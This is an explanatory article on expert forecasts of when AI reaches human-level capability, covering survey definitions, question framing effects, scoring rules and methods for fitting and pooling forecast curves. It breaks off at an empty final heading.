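# Expert forecasts of AI timelines: how forecaster experience, panel composition and feedback affect them

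## What is an AI timeline forecast, and how can it be judged?

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which artificial intelligence (AI) first reaches a stated level of capability, usually one close to human ability across most kinds of work. Policymakers, companies and researchers consult timelines when deciding how soon they need safety rules, new research or plans for the labour market. Nobody can measure the date in advance, so many published timelines rely on people's judgement. Researchers gather that judgement through expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which experts state their beliefs as probabilities or ranges.

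Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, cite nine surveys of AI experts from 2009 to 2019, before their own rounds in 2022 and 2023. They distinguish these judgement-based forecasts from model-based ones, in which a researcher calculates a date from an explicit model, for instance of growth in computing power. Model-based forecasts also involve judgement, because the researcher has to choose the model's inputs.

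### The curve behind the median year

A timeline gives, for every year t, the probability that the event will have happened by the end of that year. It is the curve F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the year the event happens. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. The "median year" in news reports is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

In practice, researchers ask each forecaster for a few pairs of a year and a probability, then fit a curve to them. Respondents to the October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues each gave three pairs. The combined curve gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Quoting only 2047 leaves out the 10% chance within roughly four years of the survey. Another group could have the same median but not reach 10% until 2042, and the two groups would then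 disagree about whether anybody should prepare now.

The curve need not reach 100% either, since some people think the event may never happen. Many questions also include a condition, which changes what the median year means. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most members of the institute's panel will agree, before 2100, that human-level AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, so the date by which experts think the event more likely than not is between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to the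 two questions may come from different people.

Grace and colleagues instead told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who expect a large war or a collapse in research funding may therefore have a later timeline than the one they reported.

### What counts as arrival

In surveys, AI researchers are mostly asked to forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and should consider whether the machines are feasible, even if nobody adopts them. The definition dates from the group's 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues,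 2017).

The same surveys ask about full automation of labour, which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition, too, concerns only whether automation is feasible. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two events should happen close together, but respondents date them decades apart.

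Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute uses one of the more exact ones, with two conditions:

- A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by the standard of 2025, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running the system costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

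This is easier than HLMI in that it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than the person, but harder in that the system has to be on sale, whereas HLMI could exist in a laboratory that never released it. Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, has a definition with four conditions, one of which involves robots. *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that this definition is too strict, because robotics lags behind other AI, and also too lax, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or arrive at new scientific ideas.

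The label HLMI has had more than one meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, quotes an older definition by Müller and Bostrom, in which HLMI means a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than doing every task. The report later presents this easier definition as if it came from the survey by Grace and colleagues, so even specialists can confuse the two.

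Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability may exist first in one company, then spread into widely used products, and only afterwards affect productivity, employment or national security. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. HLMI and full automation of labour belong to the first stage, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI also covers part of the second.

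### Where the forecasts come from

Four kinds of source supply most of the evidence:

- **Surveys of AI authors.** AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, writes to people with recent papers at leading AI venues; the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers its fourth round, which ran in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026.
- **Standing panels.** The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts regular rounds of questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters.
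- **Forecasting tournaments.** Organisers set many questions, collect probabilities and, once the outcomes are known, rank the entrants by accuracy.
- **Public forecasting platforms.** On sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, anyone can post a forecast or place a bet and revise it as news comes in.

### Three meanings of "experience"

These sources recruit people on different grounds, and "experienced" can refer to any of them.

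Experience can mean years of work in AI, which make someone a domain expert. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sorted respondents by citations, the year they began a doctorate and years in their current field. Many were not veterans, with a median of five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest, according to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

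Forecasting experience is the amount of practice a person has had in making forecasts that were later scored. A career in AI research may not provide any. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill and experience. One reason, according to 80,000 Hours, is that a researcher can publish for years as a specialist in one type of algorithm without having to think about trends across the whole field.

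A track record is a person's measured accuracy on past forecasts. Forecasting experience does not guarantee a good track record, since someone can make 500 scored forecasts and do no better than chance. A newcomer may do very well on a first batch of 50 partly through luck, so a short track record deserves less trust than a long one.

The best-known group of forecasters that researchers have selected by track record are the superforecasters. They emerged from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, held from 2011 to 2015, according to AI Impacts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Competing teams gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events, months to a year ahead. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and recruited thousands of volunteers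 online. AI Impacts reports that 83% of respondents were men, 74% were US citizens and 57% had postgraduate training. Each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them together in teams for the following year. Atanasov (2023) notes that the project selected them only by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions.

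A top 2% chosen after one season will include some people who were lucky, so the group's accuracy should fall towards the average in the next. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that it did not, two years in a row. That is good evidence of something more than luck, but it does not isolate individual skill, because the superforecasters were by then working in teams with each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* mentions that members of these teams were more likely than others to share news and question their teammates. The selection also did not test knowledge of AI, or foresight beyond about a year.

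### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Measuring a track record requires a rule for grading probabilities. A single probability between 0% and 100% is rarely just right or wrong, so graders assess many forecasts together for two qualities.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that will happen than to events that won't. A forecaster can have either without the other. For example, someone who forecasts a city's long-run average chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella because they are the same for rainy and dry days.

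The Brier score responds to both. It was the official metric of the IARPA tournament, and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes it as the squared deviation between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose that an event happens. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Had the event not happened, the two scores would change places. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. (Some researchers use Brier's original version, which adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so doubles these figures. Scores from different studies are comparable only if both use the same version.)

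Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative of this score with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero at p = q, so reporting any other probability makes the expected score worse.

A hypothetical example shows how the two qualities differ. Three people forecast the same 100 events, and all of them sort the events into the same two groups of 50. In the group they consider likely, 40 events happen, compared with 10 in the other group.

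| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% for every event | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for the likely pile, 20% for the other | Yes | Yes | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 100% for the likely pile, 0% for the other | No, overconfident | Yes | 0.20 |

Ben scores 0.09 better than Ana because he uses what he knows about the piles. Cleo knows as much as Ben but scores 0.04 worse than him by claiming certainty. With so few events, chance could easily reverse the order of the three.

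### Why timelines are hard to score

Nobody can check a forecaster's calibration on one event, and HLMI, if it comes, will arrive only once. Suppose it arrives in 2040. A forecaster who gave 30% by that year scores 0.49, and one who gave 60% scores 0.16, which is better. But one result isn't enough to tell whether the better score came from insight or from a habit of giving high numbers.

Distant forecasts also take a long time to judge, and the deadlines that pass in the meantime provide little evidence of who forecast well. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. If that year ends without HLMI, the survey's forecast will score 0.01 and a sceptic's forecast of 2% will score 0.0004. The scores differ by less than 0.01, although the survey's probability was five times the sceptic's. Only people who were confident that HLMI would arrive by then will score badly. Researchers have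 proposed ways to score distant forecasts sooner, but they all use a substitute for the real outcome.

It can also be hard to tell whether the forecast event has happened. A judge can use a news archive to settle the IARPA tournament's questions on oil prices and on changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. But no one can test a machine on "every task", so two fair-minded judges could date the arrival of HLMI years apart. The percentiles and cost limits in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leave less room for dispute, but someone would still have to compare machines with professionals in every non-physical occupation.

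Forecasters therefore lack outcome feedback, the chance to compare what they predicted with what happened. Entrants in the IARPA tournament could see more than 100 questions settled in a season and adjust, but people who forecast HLMI have seen none settled. Sarma and colleagues point out that even experts who know AI systems well have no track record on AGI. The nearest substitute is a forecast with a short deadline, such as next year's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems for AI systems). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares one set of such forecasts, which included five benchmarks, with the results. However, 80,000 Hours warns that skill at predicting near-term events may not carry over to distant and radically new ones.

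## How are experts asked when AI will arrive, and how much does the wording matter?

AI Impacts runs the longest-running series of expert timeline surveys. It has asked published AI researchers almost the same questions four times since 2016. It randomly varies the wording between respondents, so each survey also tests the effect of wording, which is large. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for set years expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to take twice as long as those who gave years for set probabilities. Respondents asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a date about 70 years later.

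### Who took part and what they read

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that for the 2016 survey, researchers contacted 1,634 people who had published papers at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The 2022 survey ran from June to August and drew on the same two conferences. In 2023 the researchers added three more conferences and a journal and wrote to about 20,000 people, 15% of whom took part. For the December 2024 survey, Portfolio reports, they sent 19,874 invitations to authors from the same six venues and received 2,052 replies (10%). They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580 respondents in the title of AI Impacts' report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

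The table shows when each survey's combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Recruited from | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 venues | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2 venues | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 6 venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 6 venues | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give the 2022 survey's original HLMI forecast of 2059. Grace and colleagues explain that small changes to their code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.

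A response rate of 10% or 15% is below the median of 26% in Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, which AI Impacts cites in the *FAQ* on its methods. In the same analysis, surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. To limit bias in who answered, AI Impacts paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page. People who ignored the invitation may still hold different views from those who accepted it, which would affect the dates in the table. The 2024 survey's researchers also think that it underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Neither problem affects the comparison between wordings, since AI Impacts assigned the wordings to participants at random.

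AI Impacts shows most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents, to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one on full automation of labour. Before sending out the survey, the researchers asked test respondents to think aloud while taking it, and used this to find and fix wording that people misread.

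### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, using one of two framings. In the fixed-years framing, half of the respondents are given three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the probability of HLMI by each. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the other half estimate the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person keeps the same framing throughout the survey, to reduce confusion.

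Suppose a respondent believes that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. She answers 10%, 50% and 90% if the question fixes the years, and 10, 20 and 50 years if it fixes the probabilities. Both sets of answers give the same points on her probability curve. Someone with other beliefs would give different points under the two framings, but they would still lie on one curve. The two halves of the sample should therefore produce roughly the same median year.

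In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040, while those given fixed years forecast a 50% chance by 2057, 17 years later. Grace and colleagues found that fixed years also led to later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appears in the same direction in three separate samples. In the 2016 survey and the pilot studies before it, the framing changed the answers to every forecasting question, not only those about HLMI.

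The published forecast gives the two framings equal weight, so the 2047 date combines quite different answers from two groups. If AI Impacts had used only one framing, the headline date could have been 2040 or 2057, even with the same respondents and the same definition of HLMI.

This gap is larger than any change in the HLMI forecast from one survey to the next, including the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023. However, the framing doesn't explain that drop, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of framings in both years. Grace and colleagues also found a statistically significant drop among fixed-probabilities respondents alone (p = 0.0001). Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The framing gap therefore leaves the date of HLMI very uncertain but gives little reason to doubt that researchers came to expect it sooner.

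The gap complicates comparisons with older surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* mentions that recent surveys of HLMI timelines had used fixed probabilities, whereas psychologists who study forecasting used fixed years. A survey that used only fixed probabilities would tend to produce earlier dates than an AI Impacts survey, even if the respondents had the same beliefs.

Nobody has established why the framings produce different forecasts. Respondents may treat the numbers in the question as hints. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may assume these are sensible dates to consider, and give a high probability only to the last. Someone who has to supply the years instead sees 10%, 50% and 90%, and may feel that such different probabilities need three dates within a familiar span, such as a career. Researchers could test this by offering some respondents 5, 10 and 25 years and others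 20, 50 and 100. If the offered years act as hints, the second group would report a later median. The middle date changed from 25 years in the 2016 survey to 20 in the 2023 survey, but the respondents and the state of AI also changed, so comparing those surveys can't isolate the effect of the dates.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is several times larger, with respondents putting full automation 56 to 104 years later. The two should arrive close together, with HLMI probably last because it covers every task. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups cannot explain the gap.

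The two forecasts are much closer at the 10% mark than at the 50% mark. In the 2023 survey, HLMI reached a 10% chance in 2027 and full automation of labour in 2037, a gap of 10 years, compared with 69 years at the 50% mark. The 2016 survey had a similar pattern, with 10% chances after 9 and 20 years respectively. Respondents allow for an early arrival under either wording, and the wording mainly affects how long they think the wait could be if it does not come early.

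The choice of question can even change the direction of the trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier, while the forecast for full automation moved 28 years later. A reader who saw only the full automation forecast would have concluded that AI researchers had become much more sceptical, even though their HLMI forecast had barely changed. Both forecasts have moved earlier since 2022.

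AI Impacts has a third method, which doesn't ask for a date. Respondents estimate how much of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area of AI has made since they joined it, and the researchers extrapolate from that rate. For example, if an area has covered a quarter of the distance that remained when someone joined five years ago, it needs another 15 years at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation.

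This somewhat supports the HLMI date, but the projection has two opposing biases. It covers one area of AI at a time, so it should give an earlier date than a projection for all tasks would. It also assumes a constant pace, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and allowing for acceleration would make the projected date earlier.

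### Possible causes of the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the cause was still unclear after the 2024 survey. They suggest several explanations, and existing data give some evidence on a few of them.

Apart from their definitions, the two questions differ in that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who expect a disruption could therefore reasonably give a later date for full automation, but they would have to think a disruption quite likely. If they consider full automation 90% likely by 2116 without a disruption, and impossible with one, they would have to give the disruption a chance of about 44% to bring the overall figure down to 50%, since 0.9 × 0.56 is roughly 0.5. Researchers could find out whether the assumption matters by including it in both questions.

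Earlier questions may also affect the answers. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. They therefore have a difficult case in mind when they reach the main question, whereas people answering the HLMI question may picture tasks in general and overlook the hardest ones. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the full-automation group the main question before the questions about individual occupations.

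Another suggested explanation is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". If that were the main cause, respondents should name manual jobs as the last to be automated. In 2023 they most often named computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Healthcare, which does involve physical skill, came third (56), ahead of management and the arts.

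The 2016 results for single occupations also count against the physical explanation, because asking about AI researchers, who work at desks, was enough to produce most of the gap between the task and occupation forecasts. Respondents educated in North America gave machines a 50% chance of replacing surgeons within 41 years and AI researchers within 124 years. The same group expected machines to do every task, including everything an AI researcher does, within 74 years. Respondents educated in Asia gave 109 years for AI researchers and 30 years for every task.

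These results fit the idea that thinking about particular jobs brings to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. They do not prove it, because respondents may also believe that a job involves more than its tasks. For instance, an AI researcher has to choose which problems are worth working on, and a respondent may not count that as a task. Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. If respondents do see jobs this way, the two questions are about different events, and part of the gap reflects a real belief that those events will happen at different times.

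Finally, some respondents may have forecast when machines will actually replace workers, which could be long after they become able to. Both definitions include the same instruction to ignore adoption, so this explains the gap only if people disregard the instruction more often when they read about jobs. Grace and colleagues think this is possible, based on their experience testing the questions. Researchers could check by asking respondents what they had imagined, since the forecast dates alone cannot confirm it.

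### Asking about a share of tasks

HLMI and full automation of labour both require machines to handle even the hardest cases. HLMI would not have arrived even if machines could do 99% of tasks, and one task that is hard to automate could delay it by decades. In a 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided this problem by asking what share of human tasks machines would be able to do.

Suppose two experts both expect machines to manage 90% of tasks by 2040, but one expects the last 10% to take five more years and the other expects it to take 60. Their dates for HLMI would be 55 years apart, although they agree about nearly all of the change that would affect workers and employers. Questions about the share of tasks machines can manage would show where the two experts agree and where they differ.

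The drawback is that somebody has to decide what counts as one task. Surgery could be a single task or several hundred, and a share of tasks can differ from the share of working hours or wages those tasks account for. Two respondents who both answer "60%" may mean different amounts of automation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI uses both approaches. Its threshold is 90% of the tasks in a job, which allows for a few that are hard to automate. But a system has to reach that threshold in every primarily non-physical occupation, so a single difficult profession can still delay the date AGI arrives.

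### The two-part question of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute used this definition in the eighth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), conducted from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It first asked panelists for the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which resembles the fixed-years framing with 2100 as the only year. It then asked for the date, assuming they do agree.

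Splitting the question lets someone who doubts that AGI will ever arrive give a sensible answer. In the fixed-probabilities framing, someone who gives HLMI only a 70% chance of ever happening cannot name a year for 90%. The LEAP format avoids this problem, but it produces a conditional date that readers can easily mistake for an overall forecast.

The table converts the experts' conditional forecast into an overall one by multiplying each probability by 0.8, their median chance of AGI before 2100.

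| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 or 2058 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The middle row is an estimate. The experts' probability is 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so if it rises steadily between those dates, it reaches 62.5% 7.5 years after 2050. The real date is probably slightly earlier, because the probability rises faster in the earlier years. It rises 25 percentage points in the 11 years before 2050 and another 25 in the 15 years after. The overall median is therefore about seven years later than the "2050" that a headline would quote.

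Superforecasters on the panel also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047. Their overall chance by 2047 is therefore about 40%, and their overall median is also later than the date the institute reports.

All of these conversions are approximate, since the two medians may come from different people. A hypothetical panel of three shows how large the error can be:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
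|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Emil | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Fay | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 20%. Multiplying the medians works well if the panelists who are most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle on both questions. That seems plausible for real experts, but confirming it would require their individual answers. With those answers, the institute could calculate each person's overall curve and then take the median.

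The wording of the definition also adds some uncertainty. In a footnote to the same article, the institute dates AGI to the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and the footnote does not mention a cost limit. Panelists who used the footnote's definition would have reason to give later dates.

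LEAP's overall median of about 2057 is some 15 years later than the 2042 median for HLMI in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, and its panelists answered more than a year later, after further progress in AI, both of which would suggest an earlier date. But the LEAP question also requires a product on sale and the agreement of most of the panel, and it does not tell panelists to assume that science continues undisturbed, which would suggest a later one. Different people also answered the two surveys, so nobody can say how much of the 15 years comes from wording and how much from a real disagreement about the speed of AI progress.

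### How stable are the beliefs behind the dates?

Many AI researchers probably work out an answer when they see the question, using whatever it brings to mind. If they already had a settled curve in mind, the two framings would pick out different points on it and the results would agree. The survey encourages answers worked out on the spot, because respondents have about 15 minutes for all of the topics and may never have put a probability on HLMI before.

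Experts' answers are fairly repeatable for a given question and much less so when the question changes. Toby Walsh put an almost identical HLMI question to other experts in 2017, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares the medians, which fall within eight years of each other: 2061 for his AI experts, 2065 for his roboticists and 2057 for the 2016 respondents. (The 2061 in the first table comes from the combined curve, which is a different calculation.) Similar results from similarly worded surveys are weak evidence that the date is right, because the shared wording may have produced them.

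Some changes of wording have little effect. AI Impacts has three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, one of which covers only the next hundred years. In 2023 the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. But medians can hide differences when people choose round numbers, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. Adding a deadline should also lower the probability unless people expect nearly all of the danger to come before it, so the similar answers may mean that some respondents paid no attention to the hundred-year limit.

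HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can check which framing is more accurate, and both 2040 and 2057 could be far off. Grace and colleagues give the framings equal weight because they have no evidence in favour of either. That is reasonable, but it does not guarantee a better forecast. The fixed-probabilities answer would be closer than the average if HLMI arrived in 2040, and the fixed-years answer would be closer if it arrived in 2060.

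Shorter forecasts could partly test which framing is more accurate. AI Impacts used both framings for its questions about individual tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and respondents in 2016 expected machines to reach 20 of 32 such milestones within ten years. Researchers could now score each framing against what happened. The 2016 sample may be too small, since some milestones had only 24 respondents, or about a dozen for each framing. The 2023 survey has around 250 for each task, and many of its forecasts can be checked by 2033. Even if one framing is clearly more accurate for laundry within ten years, it may not be more accurate for every human task within 40.

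## How are many answers turned into one distribution?

Each respondent to an AI Impacts survey supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, but the published forecast is a smooth curve covering every year. The analyst first fits a continuous distribution to each person's three points, then combines the fitted curves into one. Both steps require the analyst to make choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts to test how much these choices matter. The combined forecast depended heavily on the rule for combining the curves and hardly at all on the type of curve fitted.

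### Fitting a curve to three points

Respondents type numbers into text boxes and never see the curve that an analyst later fits to their answers. Adamczewski thinks it may be better to report the raw answers for a single version of a single question. But analysts need full curves to combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers.

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. Its density at t years is

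f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

The analyst can adjust the shape k and the scale θ, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1.

A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers to the three fixed-probabilities questions in 2023. With a shape of 1, the gamma curve simplifies to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ), and a scale θ of 28.9 years puts its median at 20 years. The table compares this curve with one that has a shape of 1.5 and the same median.

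| | Within 5 years | Within 20 | Within 50 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | not asked |
| Gamma, shape 1 | 16% | 50% | 82% | 96.9% |
| Gamma, shape 1.5 | 10% | 50% | 88% | 99.2% |

The shape-1 curve keeps the respondent's median but raises the probability of HLMI within five years from 10% to 16%, and of a wait longer than 50 years from 10% to 18%. Under this curve, if HLMI has not yet arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next year is always 3.4%. Her answers imply that this chance rises from about 2% at first to about 5% after two decades.

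Shape 1.5 fits her answers much better than shape 1, so a program that minimises squared errors would choose it. But the chance of a wait of more than a century is 3.1% with shape 1 and 0.8% with shape 1.5, a fourfold difference, and she said nothing about waits that long.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points exactly. Most of the fits Adamczewski checked were acceptable, but he considers more than 15% of them extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into several thousand to 1. Earlier analyses minimised the squared difference between probabilities, which counts an error of 0.05 the same near 50% as near 99%. As a result, the fitted curve often matches two points closely and misses the 10% or 90% point by a wide margin.

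Adamczewski tried two remedies. First, he minimised the log loss, −Σ[p log p̂ + (1 − p) log(1 − p̂)], where p is the respondent's probability and p̂ the curve's. This penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. Second, he used curves of his own design that pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much, and he does not fully understand why. Part of the reason may be that averaging dilutes individual errors. If 15% of the fitted curves were 10 percentage points too high in some year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high.

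### Three rules for combining forecasts

An analyst can choose a probability and average the years people give for it, or choose a year and average the probabilities. Averaging years works badly because some respondents write "never", which Grace and colleagues enter as 100,000,000 years. In the 2023 data, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. About three "never" answers from the roughly 390 people who saw that version of the question would produce such a mean. When analysts average probabilities instead, a "never" counts as a chance close to zero.

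Suppose three experts give HLMI a 5%, 30% and 90% chance of arriving by 2040. Analysts could combine these in at least three ways:

- The mean of probabilities is (5 + 30 + 90) / 3, or about 42%.
- The median is the middle answer, 30%.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). This gives 0.053, 0.43 and 9, which multiply to 0.203. The cube root is 0.588, and converting back gives 0.588 / 1.588, or about 37%.

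The rules differ most in how they respond when one expert becomes more extreme.

| Experts' answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 30%, 90% | 42% | 30% | 37% |
| 5%, 30%, 99% | 45% | 30% | 57% |
| 0.5%, 30%, 90% | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| 0%, 30%, 90% | 40% | 30% | 0% |

The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, the mean is correct, because each answer is equally likely to be right. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* favours the mean, using the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. Their mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

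The geometric mean makes more sense if an extreme answer reflects strong evidence. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) compares both rules with what an ideal Bayesian would conclude after learning other people's opinions. Geometric pooling can reach the same conclusion under certain assumptions. When everyone starts from the same prior, averaging probabilities can do so only in trivial cases. But an extreme answer may also come from overconfidence, and then the geometric mean gives it too much influence.

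Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean for the AI Impacts data. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, as in the last row of the table. He tried capping extreme values and found that the geometric mean roughly matches the ordinary mean if the caps are about 10% and 90%. Those caps are severe for a survey that asks people for 10% and 90% dates, and other caps give quite different curves.

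The rule is easier to apply to a collection of published forecasts. When Atkinson updated Epoch AI's review of AI timelines, he fitted gamma curves to the forecasts and combined them using the geometric mean of odds. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of AGI by 2024, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2104. He describes this as close to the result of the review's other method.

### How far the dates moved

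Adamczewski's preferred analysis takes the median of the curves. It also pools the answers about tasks (HLMI) with those about occupations (full automation of labour), giving each question equal weight. He compares the resulting dates with those from the earlier method, which used gamma curves and the mean.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
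| Earlier method, full automation of labour | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both questions pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the earlier method gives 2110 for full automation of labour, slightly before the published 2116.)

When Adamczewski keeps the two questions separate, his method gives almost the same median years as the earlier one, so the 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073 comes mainly from adding the occupation answers. The combining rule matters more at the two ends of the distribution. On every question he plots, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, which makes the median forecast look more confident. The mean rises early because it includes a minority of respondents who give high probabilities for the next few years, and the median leaves them out. Someone deciding whether to prepare for early arrival could reach a different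 conclusion from the same answers depending on which curve they use.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly for convenience, since the median of the years and the median of the probabilities give the same curve. He is moderately confident about pooling the questions, partly because readers tend to remember only one of the two dates. Of 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. The objection to pooling is that if respondents see tasks and occupations as different, the pooled curve is not a forecast of either event.

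### What a single median year hides

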